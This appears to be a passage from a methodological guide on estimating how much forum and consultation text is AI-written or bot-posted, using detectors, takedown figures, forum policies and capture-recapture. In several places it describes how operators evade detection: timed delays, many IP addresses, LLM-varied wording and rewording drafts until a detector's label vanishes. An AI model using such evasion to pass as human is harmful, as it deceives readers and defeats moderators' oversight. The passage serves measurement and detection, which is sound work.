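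Timing is the simplest signal. One Hacker News account posted two comments on different stories within the same minute, totalling 146 words. Someone typing 40 words a minute would need more than three and a half minutes to write that much, even without reading either story. The user denied being a bot and claimed to be just overeager. A person could have written both comments beforehand and posted them together, so a long run of such pairs would be better evidence than one. Activity at every hour of the day is another sign, although several people may share an account. Bot operators can avoid both signals by making the bot wait between comments and stop at night.

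An account that comments exactly once on every new post may also be a program that runs once per post, since a person who follows twenty newsletters will skip some posts and argue at length under others. Sam Illingworth, who writes the newsletter Slow AI, looked for this 1:1 pattern on Substack in *Your Favourite Commenter Might Not Be Writing Their Own Comments* (April 2026). He collected 4,929 comments, profiled 595 accounts, ran what he calls a Turing test, and set "canary traps", which are planted details that expose whoever repeats them. For example, a writer might hide a sentence in a post where human readers won't see it and wait for a comment that responds to it.

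The audit's main finding is that real people were using AI agents to comment on their behalf. Their accounts would pass a check for a real owner, even though the owner may never have read the post. Triggering a trap hidden in a post is much stronger evidence of AI use than a 1:1 ratio of comments to posts, which a conscientious reader could also have. Still, a person who pastes the post into ChatGPT and asks for a reply could trigger the same trap as an autonomous agent. The 4,929 comments are all those the audit examined, not just those written by AI.

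Downes (2026), an education researcher, discusses the audit on his site and connects the practice with ghost commenting on LinkedIn, where people outsource their comments to gain visibility. He also suspects that AI wrote much of the audit, though he concedes he can't prove it. Even if he is right, that would not invalidate the audit's data.

Repeated templates may reveal accounts that use the same model or prompt. *The Comments Got Good. That's How I Knew* describes how Parfenov became suspicious of unusually thoughtful comments under his own article on DEV Community, a site for programmers. Many praised a specific phrase, added a technical point, told a story with a number in it, and named a product. He then collected 1,366 comments by 346 accounts under 38 other articles. The most active accounts commented on 14 to 22 articles each, and 13 accounts used the phrase "exactly the kind of".

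Parfenov argues that 13 strangers would not independently converge on that phrase. But it is ordinary English, and if it occurred in one in a hundred human comments, he could expect about 14 examples. Two other phrases on his list, "this is exactly the" and "is exactly the kind", overlap with it, so one sentence can count three times. He has no baseline from before ChatGPT to show how often people on the site used these phrases on their own. Only four accounts followed the whole template. The product mentions may be better evidence of promotion than of AI use, and Parfenov acknowledges that he can't prove any of the accounts is a bot.

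Coordinated arrival means that many accounts appear or become active at about the same time and support the same view. If a forum usually gets 20 new accounts a day and 300 join within an hour to oppose a housing plan, an operator could be running them, but a newspaper article or a residents' group's email to its members could also have prompted people to join. Real campaigns often provide a text to copy, so even identical comments don't prove that an operator is involved. Groups of accounts that keep arriving together in unrelated discussions are stronger evidence.

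The most direct evidence is text that a chatbot addressed to its user, such as a refusal that begins "As an AI language model". Someone who posts this by accident has almost certainly copied or automated a model's output. Gray calls such cases in scholarly papers undeniable but rare, with a few dozen among several million papers a year. On a forum, a researcher also has to read the context, because people quote these phrases as jokes. A search for leaked refusals therefore finds a few careless users but is almost useless for estimating prevalence. If leaked refusals become less common, it might only be because newer models refuse less often or operators have added a filter.

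### How bot detectors mislabel ordinary users

Bot detectors combine signals like these into a score for each account. Critics object that many ordinary people also post often, repeat themselves and join in with a crowd. Graham and Carlon (2026), in *On the Internet no-one knows you’re not a bot*, studied the repeated posting of the mushroom emoji on Reddit, which looked automated but had become a way for people to show they belonged to the group. They use the word "botting" for repetitive posting by hand, by program or both, and reject a strict division between human and automated posting.

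Combining signals helps less when they can occur together in the same person. If posting unusually fast, repeating phrases and being active at all hours were unrelated habits, each found in 5% of people, only about one person in 8,000 would have all three. But a devoted fan who spends all day in one community may well have all three, and a detector that treats the signals as independent would greatly overestimate the chance that this fan is a bot. As with text detectors, even a small false positive rate can make most flags wrong when bots are rare.

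Automation is also different from AI writing. A weather service that posts its forecasts automatically may not use a language model, while a person who pastes ChatGPT's replies into a thread a few times a week has a normal account history. A count of automated accounts will include the weather service and miss the person, so it is not an estimate of AI-written text. Researchers can measure how often their detector mislabels people by testing it on accounts whose owners they have interviewed. The test should include heavy users and fan communities as well as typical accounts.

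When platforms remove accounts, they can use IP addresses, device information and payment details that outside researchers never see. The operators of public consultations have some of the same information.

### Automated responses to a UK vaping consultation

In autumn 2023, the UK government asked the public about its plans for a smoke-free generation and for limits on vaping. According to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024), automated programs submitted 90,835 of the 118,756 responses. Officials excluded these and analysed the remaining 27,921.

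Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore returned to the case in October 2026 in the journal *Tobacco Control*, using the published reports and a freedom of information request to find out what the excluded responses contained. Almost all of them opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. According to the University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), this was the first documented case of bots interfering with an official health consultation on a large scale.

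Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), a report on the study, puts support for the restrictions at 79.6% of respondents when the automated responses are excluded. With every response included, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose the restrictions.

Some news reports, including Bowthorpe (2026), *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*, and the Guardian's coverage, attributed the responses to AI, but the study itself does not identify the technology. The form had 27 boxes for written comments, but Bot Mutiny reports that the excluded responses contained only multiple-choice answers and that all but two answered just three questions. A simple script can do that without a language model. The case is therefore good evidence of automated participation but no evidence of AI-written text, and adding its 76% to estimates of AI prevalence would be a mistake.

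The evidence for automation comes from how the responses arrived. The UK government looked for data that did not fit the path a person takes through the form. For example, a response might answer a question without a visit to the page that leads to it. Many responses were also duplicates that came in quick succession from a small number of IP addresses. These patterns are weak evidence on their own, since thousands of people who agree can tick the same three boxes, and people in offices and universities often share an address. An impossible path through the form is much harder to explain without automation, although a browser fault could produce a few cases.

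Maani and Gilmore could not check the classification because the health department refused to release metadata and has not published its exact detection methods. They think the scale and one-sidedness of the responses suggest a coordinated campaign, but they could not establish who was behind it. They compare the consultation with an earlier one on plain cigarette packaging, in which 665,989 of 668,433 responses came from campaigns. Campaign responses can come from real people who sign a prepared text, so the volume alone would not have justified excluding them.

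The method worked because the operator was careless. A program that opened every page in order, waited a plausible time and used many addresses would have passed the test for impossible paths. If it had also used a language model to fill in the comment boxes, each response would have had different wording, and officials would have found no duplicates. Maani told the Guardian that the threat is future campaigns that are harder to catch. The department recognised 90,835 responses as automated, and the number of automated responses among the other 27,921 is unknown.

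## Reading takedown reports and moderation records

The UK's health department could count only the responses it recognised as automated. Takedown data, the figures that platforms and AI companies publish on the content and accounts they have removed, also leaves out what companies failed to detect. Most of these figures combine AI-written text with other abuse, because companies sort removals by the rule broken, and few of those rules concern AI.

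### What Reddit's figures count

Reddit publishes a transparency report twice a year. From July to December 2025, users created 2.2 billion posts and comments. Reddit counted 154,198,211 posts and comments taken down in the same period, about 7% of the number created. Moderators, the volunteers who run Reddit's communities, removed over 81 million of these. They can remove a post for being off-topic or badly formatted, so many of these removals have nothing to do with abuse. The other 73 million or so were either removed by administrators, who work for Reddit, or deleted by the users who posted them.

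Spam accounted for 54% of administrators' removals across all types of content, including private messages. Reddit has also used a broader category, content manipulation, which adds abuses such as vote rigging. Neither category separates AI-written text from other abuse. People can write spam by hand, and an AI-written comment that fits the thread may not be spam. According to *Reddit Takes On Bots With 'Human Verification' Requirements*, a Slashdot post (2026), using AI to write posts or comments doesn't break Reddit's own policies. Some communities forbid it, but when their moderators remove an AI-written comment, the removal is counted in the same 81 million as removals of badly formatted posts.

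Reddit has since released several daily figures. In the table below, the first comes from Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026), the second from Hutchinson's *Reddit reports more than 23M daily spam views* (2026), and the other two from PPC Land.

| Daily figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | Bot and spam accounts that Reddit removes |
| 25,000 | Spam posts and comments that its updated AI systems stop |
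| 23 million | Views that spam would have had if Reddit had not caught it first |
| 2 million | Votes by inauthentic accounts that Reddit takes out of the public tally |

The 25,000 posts and comments equal about 0.2% of the 12 million that users created on an average day in late 2025. This is not Reddit's spam rate, because it leaves out spam that other systems caught or that nobody caught. The 23 million figure is an estimate of views that didn't happen. If both figures covered the same items, each item would have averaged about 920 views. Most comments get far fewer, so either a few popular posts account for most of the views or the view figure includes spam that the item count omits.

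### What Meta and the AI companies can see

Meta's reports on coordinated networks count the accounts, pages and groups that it removes for working together under false identities. These counts can include networks that have never used a language model, and they leave out a person who posts AI-written comments under their own name. Meta's other categories can be just as misleading as measures of AI-written participation. For example, Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) lists over 344,000 removed ads for "nudify" apps, but these apps use AI to make fake nude images rather than text.

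When OpenAI and Anthropic investigate an account, they can examine its prompts and the model's output, which are much better evidence of what their models wrote than a detector can provide. But they only know that a user posted the output if their investigators find it online. They also can't see text from other companies' models, or from open models that an operator runs on their own computers.

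Three of OpenAI's reports, from June, August and October 2026, describe five groups of accounts that the company banned. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* covers two groups that probably originated in China. One generated social media comments claiming that data centres were raising families' electricity bills. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an investigation that began with AI-generated posts and led to a fake think tank with a website full of copied academic work. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

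OpenAI's October report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, shows why banned accounts are a poor proxy for AI-written posts. It covers one Russian and one Iranian operation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Russians mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors, and that in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with it. Much of what their fake research centre in Latin America published appeared to be original work by local employees who didn't know whom they were working for, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). Yet OpenAI rated the Russian operation Category 5 on its six-step scale of impact, the first it had disrupted at that level.

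The Iranian operation generated comments that portrayed the United States as aggressive and Iran as a victim resisting pressure, according to i24NEWS's *Iran-based network used AI and fake journalists to place articles* (2026). The operation also placed almost 100 articles on news sites under invented names. The operators used ChatGPT to check and revise articles, so some may be AI-edited rather than AI-written. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) points out that one of the invented authors, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Adding Meta's networks to OpenAI's could therefore count the same operation twice.

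### Why removals are not prevalence

The number of removals depends on how much abuse there is and how much of it the platform catches. If every removal is correct,

total number = removals / share caught

Suppose a platform removes 1,000 AI-written comments one year and 2,000 the next. If it caught 20% of all AI-written comments in the first year and 50% in the second, the number posted fell from 5,000 to 4,000 even though removals doubled. If it had still caught only 20% in the second year, the same published count of 2,000 would mean that the number posted had doubled to 10,000.

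Changes in enforcement also have a large effect on real figures. Reddit reports that its actions against hate and harassment rose by 200% after it improved and expanded its automated systems. This increase is not evidence that users became more hateful, though they may have. Removals can fall for similar reasons. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech, and it later made its use of automated systems more targeted. Both changes could reduce removals even if people posted the same things.

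Reported removal counts sometimes change only because the record-keeping changes. YouTube first reported 228 million comment removals for the first quarter of 2019, then revised the number because its system had recorded some removals incorrectly, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) state that Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter. The share that broke Meta's rules could be higher or lower.

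### What platforms would need to add

The most useful addition would be a random audit of what is still online. Suppose a platform removes 2,000 comments as AI-written, and a check shows that 90% of these removals were correct, so the platform caught 1,800 AI-written comments. It then examines a random 10,000 of the million comments still on the site and finds 30 that are AI-written, which implies about 3,000 in total. The platform therefore caught 1,800 of about 4,800 AI-written comments, or 37.5%. Because the audit found only 30, the share caught could be anywhere from about 30% to 47%.

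This kind of audit works best for fake accounts, because staff can check devices and IP addresses. Auditing AI authorship is harder. If staff use a detector to decide which of the 10,000 comments are AI-written, the audit will include the detector's errors and miss the same comments the platform missed.

Appeals provide some evidence of wrongful removals. If users appeal 100 of the 2,000 removals and win 60 of the appeals, at least 3% of the removals were wrong. The true error rate could be well above 3%, since some people don't bother to appeal. But the 60% success rate can't be applied to all removals, because people who wrote their own comments are more likely to appeal than spammers. In its report for the third quarter of 2025, Meta began publishing figures on what it calls enforcement precision, the share of removals that were correct. These figures help measure wrongful removals but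 not the posts that Meta missed.

Figures on views before removal would show how much the removed posts mattered. A thousand comments that moderators removed after five views each had less influence than ten that stayed up for a week and got 2,000 views each. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By AI Stealth Marketing In Brand Citation Race* (2026), Reddit has reduced users' exposure to spam by 20%. It could have done this by catching spam sooner, even if spammers posted as much as before.

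### Hacker News's ban and its flags

Forums that forbid or restrict AI-written text create records more specific than a platform's spam figures. Hacker News banned AI-generated and AI-edited comments in March 2026. The ban does not cover articles users link to, and the site's moderator dang calls enforcement "a separate question".

In July, levkk asked in *Ask HN* for a way to mark articles as AI-generated without lowering their rank, so that readers could skip them. dang replied that the site had always resisted such tags but he wouldn't rule it out. He does plan to ask users for a reason when they flag a post, which is how they report rule-breaking, and suspected AI writing will be one of the options. Another user asked whether this meant AI-generated articles already broke the rules. dang said he didn't know for sure yet.

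Adding reasons to flags would make the record much more informative. In the same thread, a user accused another user, westurner, of posting an AI-written comment, and westurner denied it. One of westurner's other comments is marked "[flagged]", but readers can't tell whether people flagged it for suspected AI use, rudeness or something else. Even with reasons, the flags would only count readers' suspicions, so they would leave out AI comments disguised well enough that readers didn't suspect them.

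The record also depends on whose flags the moderators accept. A user named sph complained of losing privileges after flagging or vouching for posts that moderators judged differently. Vouching can restore a comment that has disappeared. In emails quoted by sph, dang explained that sph had vouched for too many comments that broke the guidelines, and offered to look again once sph's record improved. This is reasonable moderation, but it means a change in the number of flags could come from a change in who can flag.

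dang also keeps a public list of comments in which readers object to AI-written articles, and sends it to people who ask why users flagged their work. The list is good evidence that many readers dislike such articles. It can't be used to estimate how common they are, because articles that nobody complained about aren't on it.

### LessWrong's rules

LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, barred first-time writers from using any AI text in a 2025 policy. Established users could have AI help if they added significant value, vouched for everything in the result and spent at least a minute on every 50 words, but moderators could not check how long they had spent. Users could also put unedited AI output in a labelled section that readers had to click to open. An AI agent could post only with a person who put real work into the text and vouched for it, apart from a narrow exception for information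 important to humanity's future.

The policy also told users to avoid the typical style of an AI assistant. One commenter objected that people could comply by adding an instruction to their prompt. Another was confident that many new submissions were AI-generated, and thought they had become much harder to recognise within a month or two.

LessWrong's 2026 policy revision requires users to put text that a model has written or substantially edited into labelled blocks. A few line edits don't require a block, but rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs does. A detector scans everything outside the blocks, and the site automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, including those by established users.

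Critics called this a ban. The moderators replied that the new policy is more permissive than the old one, because users may now publish as much AI text as they like in the blocks. The critics' more persuasive point is that readers may skip anything with an AI label, however much work went into it. One established writer dictates drafts, has a model clean them up and edits the result. He would have preferred a tag that let authors indicate how much AI help they had. The moderators told him lightly edited dictation needs no block, and that their detector would not have flagged any of the posts he was worried about.

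The moderators rejected the tag because they want posts to serve as testimony. If a post labelled "50% AI-written" contains the sentence "I was surprised by this result", readers can't tell whether the author was surprised or the model made it up. The writer offered to vouch for the whole text instead. The moderators answered that people, including respected users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether a model's wording matches what they think. Another user's experience partly supports them. He had written two thirds of a long series from transcripts that a model had cleaned up, and was happy with the result until he reread it, found it "basically useless" and replaced almost every sentence. But he mostly blamed his own dictation, which had left out too much, rather than the model.

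Another objection is that honest users will follow the rule while others ignore it and post more. An automatic detector reduces this advantage only for people whose text it catches.

### What a list of rejected posts can tell

LessWrong publishes a list of the posts it has rejected, with reasons. During the debate about the new policy, a critic searched the list and found that moderators had manually rejected about 12 posts for AI writing in six months. The site had accepted 507 posts in February alone. The critic concluded that manual rejections for AI writing affected less than 1% of posts, and argued that it might be worth putting up with far more AI posts to find the occasional good one.

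The arithmetic is right. At February's rate, the site would accept about 3,000 posts in six months, and 12 manual rejections equal 0.4% of that. But the critic also noted that most rejections for AI writing were automatic, and the 12 don't include those. The number could be low because the detector stopped most AI-written posts before a moderator saw them. One of the moderators cited the same list as evidence for the opposite view, and asked the critic whether the site would be better if it allowed such posts without labels.

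The list is well suited to answering the moderator's question because anyone can read the rejected posts and judge their quality. Researchers can run a second detector on them to see how often it agrees with the first. They cannot use the list to determine how many accepted posts are AI-written, or how many people didn't submit AI-written posts because they knew the rule. If a moderator rejects an AI-written post for being off-topic, it may not count as an AI rejection.

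Some of the posts rejected for AI writing may be false positives. LessWrong also planned to lower its detection threshold under the new policy. That would increase rejections even if people submitted the same posts, so comparing rejections in 2025 and 2026 would mix the effect of the threshold with any change in AI use. With detector scores for all submissions, including accepted ones, researchers could apply the same threshold to both years.

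### Disclosure on the EA Forum

The EA Forum, where people discuss effective altruism (using evidence to do as much good as possible), first asked authors to disclose AI-written text at the top of a post. Some authors disclosed AI use when they had used AI only for research or not at all. Others published low-effort AI-generated posts that opened with a claim of substantial editing. A count of disclosures would therefore have been a poor estimate of AI use, even though the rule required them.

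On 3 July 2026, EA Forum moderators replaced these notices with automatic labels (EA Forum, 2026). Pangram's detector scores each post, and the site uses the score to label it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written", or to leave it unlabelled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text get no label. Authors who disagree with a label can report their own post or email the moderators.

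Before the change, one user had suggested moving the notice further down, because the top line of an essay is the most valuable. A moderator replied that disclosure is for the reader, who might otherwise get halfway through a post before learning that a model wrote it. The moderators had seen many posts that looked worth reading but contained only a few bullet points' worth of ideas. Another user thought the rule addressed the wrong problem, because someone can repeat a model's bad research in their own words without needing a notice. This is true, but the labels are only meant to tell readers about the wording.

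A researcher could count the labels to estimate how much of the forum is AI-written, but the count would rely on Pangram's judgments and so could not independently check them. The moderators call the detector "remarkably accurate" but give no error rates. If they published the number and outcomes of disputes, that would provide some evidence of false positives. Missed AI text would remain hard to measure, especially since authors can save a draft, see which label it would get and reword it until the label disappears.

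### Reddit's checks for humans

Reddit chose to check accounts instead of text. PPC Land (2026) lists four measures in Reddit's announcement of 25 March 2026: labels for permitted automated accounts, continued removal of spam and bots, human verification of suspicious accounts, and better tools for reporting bots. The "[App]" labels have appeared on account profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026).

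Reddit asks for verification only if an account shows signs of automation, such as writing unusually fast. The user can then confirm that they are human with a passkey or Face ID. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit may restrict accounts that fail. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, has said that the checks will be rare and that they aim to confirm that an account belongs to a person, not to identify that person. One commenter on Slashdot doubted that the checks would stay limited to a few accounts.

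Someone who pastes in ChatGPT's replies will pass Reddit's check, and a bot operator who completes it on a phone may pass too. A person without a suitable device might fail. The results could still help Reddit find out how often it suspects the wrong accounts. If 700 of 1,000 suspected accounts passed, either Reddit's signals had flagged many ordinary people or many operators had completed the check by hand. To estimate how many bots it misses, Reddit would have to check a random sample of accounts it doesn't suspect, which its current policy excludes.

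## Checking an estimate and explaining why published figures disagree

Reddit does not separate AI-written text from other spam in its reports, so estimates of how much of the site is AI-written come from academics, companies and moderators. They range from about 2% to half.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, trained a detector called OSM-Det and ran it on 982,440 Reddit comments from January 2022 to July 2024. By the end of that period, it flagged 2.45% of them. Sun and colleagues call everything they collected "posts", so readers can easily mistake this figure for a share of the posts that start threads.

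Detection companies give higher figures. Lambert's *15% of Reddit Posts are Likely AI-generated in 2025* reports that Originality.ai searched Reddit for 50 unrelated nouns, took up to ten posts for each, and flagged 73 of the 497 posts as likely AI-generated. The marketing agency Siege Media worked with Pangram on 802 posts that AI search tools had cited, and attributes 82 of them to particular models, which implies that about 10% had high AI scores. A counter on GPTZero's website showed 4.8% for Reddit in June 2026. Gilbert's estimate of around 5% is probably the same number, because her article links to that page for its internet-wide figure.

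The highest figure comes from a moderator of a large storytelling community, who guessed that up to half of its submissions might be AI-written.

| Source | Share | Unit | Period | Minimum length | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 2.45% | Comments | July 2024 | 150 characters | OSM-Det |
| GPTZero | 4.8% | Scanned texts | June 2026 | Not given | GPTZero |
| Pangram's browsing data | 2% and 12% | Replies and top-level posts | April–June 2026 | 50 words | Pangram |
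| Siege Media | About 10% | Posts cited by AI search tools | February–March 2026 | Not given | Pangram |
| Lambert | 14.7% | Posts from keyword searches | 2025 | 50 words | Originality.ai |
| Moderator | Up to 50% | Submissions to one community | Not given | None | Personal judgement |

All of these are raw figures, without a correction for errors.

### Which differences are real

The clearest real difference is between posts and comments, since Pangram used one detector for both and still found a sixfold gap. Sun and colleagues' figure for comments is close to Pangram's for replies, and Lambert's figure for posts is close to Pangram's for posts. Most of the apparent conflict between 2.45% and 14.7% therefore comes from comparing comments with posts. PPC Land's *LinkedIn carries 62% of flagged AI content, Pangram data shows* suggests that the gap may exist because Reddit's spam controls look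 for accounts that post in bulk, which catches mass replies but can miss an occasional AI-written post.

The close match is partly luck, because the detectors make different errors. OSM-Det flagged about 1.3% of comments in the months before ChatGPT, and 1.7% of 53,321 human-written Reddit texts. If it catches 98% of AI-written comments, the Rogan-Gladen correction reduces the flagged share of 2.45% to 1.2% with the lower false-positive rate and 0.8% with the higher one. If it catches only 60%, the results are 2.0% and 1.3%. In all four cases, more than half of the flags are false positives.

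Lambert gives no error rate for Reddit, but the article contains enough to estimate one. The flagged share rose by 146.3% between 2021 and 2024, when it reached 13%, so it must have been about 5.3% in 2021. If the detector still wrongly flags that share of human posts, the 14.7% for 2025 falls to about 10%, or somewhat more if the detector also misses AI text. Lambert calls the rise from 13% to 14.7% notable, but with only 497 posts, sampling error alone gives the 2025 figure a range of about 12% to 18%. Originality.ai also changed how it collected posts between the two years.

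It is hard to tell how much of the disagreement comes from the different dates. In Sun and colleagues' data, the flagged share of comments stayed between 1.9% and 3% from March 2023 to July 2024, and Pangram found about 2% two years later. Because Pangram's detector raises far fewer false alarms, the true share could have risen from about 1% to 2% while the published figures stayed about the same. The two studies also set different minimum lengths. A comment of 150 characters has fewer than 30 words, so Pangram would have left it out.

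Reddit's low rate compared with other sites is probably real. OSM-Det flagged 37% of Medium articles in October 2024 and between 20% and 31% of Quora answers during that year. False positives can't explain gaps that large, because the detector's false positive rates on Medium, Quora and Reddit were all between 1.3% and 1.9%. Words that models use unusually often, such as "crucial" and "essential", also became more common on Medium and Quora but not on Reddit. This evidence is only partly independent, because Sun and colleagues took the word list from the same collection of texts they used to train the detector.

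Results also differ between Reddit communities. Siege Media reports an average AI score of 0.215 in technology and marketing communities and 0.001 elsewhere. The direction of this difference is believable because the same detector scored both groups, but the figures for single communities are not. The 75% for r/TechSEO comes from three posts out of four, so the true share could be anywhere from about 19% to 99%. The peaks of up to 8.5% that La Cava and colleagues found were also for single communities in single months, so they do not contradict a site-wide figure of 2%.

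### Could half of the submissions be AI-written?

The moderator's guess has no stated period or definition, and the detector figures for storytelling communities are too poor to test it. *Are You Getting Advice from a Human or Bot?*, by Originality.ai founder Gillham, covers r/AmItheAsshole, where people describe a quarrel and ask who was in the wrong. The company flagged 12.5% of the subreddit's 2023 posts, with a peak of 30% in November. It also flagged 8% of posts from 2019, long before ChatGPT, and then none for the next three years. Gillham gives no sample sizes, but such swings among human-written posts suggest the samples were small.

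Gillham's *174% Increase in AI Content in Popular Writing Subreddits* reports that the share of stories a detector flagged as AI-written on r/nosleep, a horror forum, rose from 15% in 2023 to 41% in early 2024. The 174% in the title is the increase on this one forum, and Gillham concedes that there was little data for 2024. The detector also flagged 30% of the forum's top-rated stories of all time. Many of those were probably written before ChatGPT existed, in which case the detector misclassifies a good deal of human horror fiction as AI.

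Datomancer's *How much of Reddit is just AI slop* (2025), a hobbyist's analysis, opens by claiming that 23% of r/AmItheAsshole posts are potentially AI-written. Its score gives quotation marks a weight of 60% and dashes 30%, but people describing a quarrel naturally quote what was said. Only 46 of the 996 posts, under 5%, scored as likely or very likely AI, and the rest of the 23% fell under "Needs Review". Datomancer warns that the analysis is almost certainly wrong, but later describes 25% to 30% of the top posts in two communities as "probably AI".

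The moderator could still be right, because moderators see submissions that readers never do. If half of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, and moderators remove 450 of the AI-written ones and 150 of the human-written ones, 50 of the remaining 400 are AI-written, or 12.5%.

Moderators' impressions also err in both directions. Gilbert admits that the AskHistorians team sometimes mistakes real people for bots and bans them. *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023), a study of how Reddit moderators deal with AI-generated content, takes its title from a moderator's remark about the cases moderators miss. Moderators also spend much of their time on reported posts, which are not typical of what people submit. A moderator would make a better guess by judging 200 randomly chosen submissions and recording each verdict.

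### Adding texts of known origin

Researchers can check an estimate by mixing texts of known origin into an offline copy of the sample. They can use the same old comments and model-written replies that they use to measure a detector's error rates. They remove dates and usernames, shuffle these texts in with the rest, and put everything through the same steps. They post nothing on the forum, so no reader is deceived.

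Adding texts of known origin to the sample tests the whole procedure, including text cleaning, the minimum length and any human reviewers, while a detector's published error rates cover only the detector. Reviewers should not know which texts were added. The test also works for methods that use no detector, such as asking moderators to judge each comment.

Suppose a detector flags 150 of 3,000 comments, and its maker reports a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 1%. The corrected estimate of the AI-written share is 5.1%. Researchers then add 200 AI-written replies, and the detector flags 80 of them instead of the expected 160. Its sensitivity on this forum is therefore about 40%, and the estimate roughly doubles to 10.3%.

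A detector can perform badly on a forum even if it performs well elsewhere. When Sun and colleagues trained theirs without any social media text, it was 97.5% accurate on Medium articles but 63% accurate on Reddit comments. Adding social media text to the training data raised its accuracy on Reddit comments to 98%.

Even that 98% may be too optimistic, because it depends on how the researchers produced the AI text. Sun and colleagues asked models for Reddit answers with "an introduction, body, and conclusion". People who want to pass unnoticed would ask for something shorter and more casual. The added texts should therefore include some written by models told to use slang or make typing errors. They should also come from several models, because Ibrahim and Zaki found that a detector can miss much more text from some models than from others.

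The number of texts matters as much as their variety. Datomancer tested the punctuation score on one human story and one AI story. The score classified both correctly, but random guessing would do the same a quarter of the time.

### Capture-recapture

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method can estimate how many AI-run accounts a forum has, including those nobody has found.

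Suppose a detector finds 200 such accounts. Moderators, who have not seen the detector's results, find 150, and 60 accounts are on both lists. The detector found 60 of the moderators' 150 accounts, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the AI-run accounts, its 200 are 40% of the total, so the total is 500. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ accounts and m accounts on both,

N = n₁n₂ / m

Here the estimated total is 200 × 150 / 60 = 500 accounts. The two lists contain 290 different accounts, so about 210 are on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the total could range from roughly 420 to 580.

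The formula assumes that accounts on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the other. But some accounts are easy for everybody to spot. The detector and the moderators will probably both catch an account that posts long, polished replies all night, and both may miss one that posts short, sloppy replies. This makes the overlap between the lists too large, so the detector seems more thorough than it is and the estimated total is too low.

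For example, suppose the forum has 1,000 AI-run accounts, of which 400 are careless and 600 are careful. The detector finds 180 careless and 20 careful accounts, and the moderators find 132 and 18. If the two searches are independent within each group, their lists will share about 59 careless accounts and one careful one. The lists again contain 200 and 150 accounts with 60 on both, so the formula still gives 500, half the true number.

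Other problems push the estimate up. If an automatic filter removes the accounts it catches before moderators see them, the overlap will be too small and the total too high. Including ordinary users on the lists also raises the estimate. If 50 of the detector's accounts and 30 of the moderators' belong to people who write their own comments, and none of these are on both lists, the correct estimate is 150 × 120 / 60 = 300, not 200 × 150 / 60 = 500.

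The method works best when the two lists depend on different evidence. Pairing a detector with a check of posting times is better than pairing it with a moderator if both react to polished prose, although a careful operator could evade both the detector and the timing check. If the lists contain few mistakes and the moderators saw everything the detector checked, the safest reading of an estimate of 500 is "probably at least 500". The result is a number of accounts, not a share of comments.

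### What to ask of a published percentage

A reader can judge most published figures by asking five questions.

- What counts as AI-written? Siege Media's category includes posts that are only "possibly" AI-generated, and Sun and colleagues trained their detector to flag comments that a model had merely polished. Siege Media's wording also leaves it unclear whether 16% or 84% of posts in technology communities are AI-generated. The average score of 0.215 makes 16% far more likely.
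- What is it a percentage of? The answer should cover the unit, the dates, the minimum length and how the researchers chose the texts. In their abstract, Sun and colleagues describe a rise on Quora from 2.06% to 38.95% between January 2022 and October 2024. But 38.95% was the peak, in August 2023, and by autumn 2024 the share was down to about 20%.
- How often is the detector wrong on this forum? The source should give the share of the forum's old comments that it flags and the share of known AI-written comments that it catches.
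- How wide is the range? At a minimum, the source should give the number of texts, so that readers can work out the sampling error. Pew Research Center does this for its figures on webpages.
- Who profits from the number? Lambert is Originality.ai's director of marketing and sales. GPTZero's counter appears next to an invitation to install its extension and a countdown to the day when the internet will be "100% AI", about five and a half years away. Siege Media offers to audit companies' Reddit citations. Reddit has the opposite interest, since it sells its data to OpenAI, as Gilbert points out, and buyers presumably want text that people wrote.

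## Measuring the effect on opinions, perceived agreement and argument

The share of a forum's text that is AI-written is a poor guide to how that text affects readers. One AI-written comment can change a reader's mind in a forum where people write 99% of the comments, and a thousand may change nothing if nobody finishes reading them. AI text can affect a discussion in at least five ways, and each needs a different kind of study.

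| Outcome | What to measure | Suitable design |
|---|---|---|
| Changed opinions | The same people's views before and after | Random assignment to AI text or to a control |
| Misjudged majorities | Readers' guesses of how many people agree, compared with a poll | Random assignment to versions of a thread with and without added AI comments |
| Narrower arguments | The number of distinct arguments in each discussion | Random assignment of whole groups |
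| Changed tone | Hostility of comments | Random assignment, or a before-and-after comparison with a similar forum or period |
| People leaving | The share of earlier participants who still post | Tracking the same accounts over time, in forums with more and less AI text |

These outcomes can change separately. Someone who reads forty comments in favour of a new road may conclude that most of the neighbours want it and still oppose it, so a survey of opinions alone would show no effect. Votes are a poor substitute for any of these measures. La Cava and colleagues found that flagged comments sometimes scored higher than others, but people upvote comments for being funny as well as convincing.

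### The University of Zurich's experiment on r/changemyview

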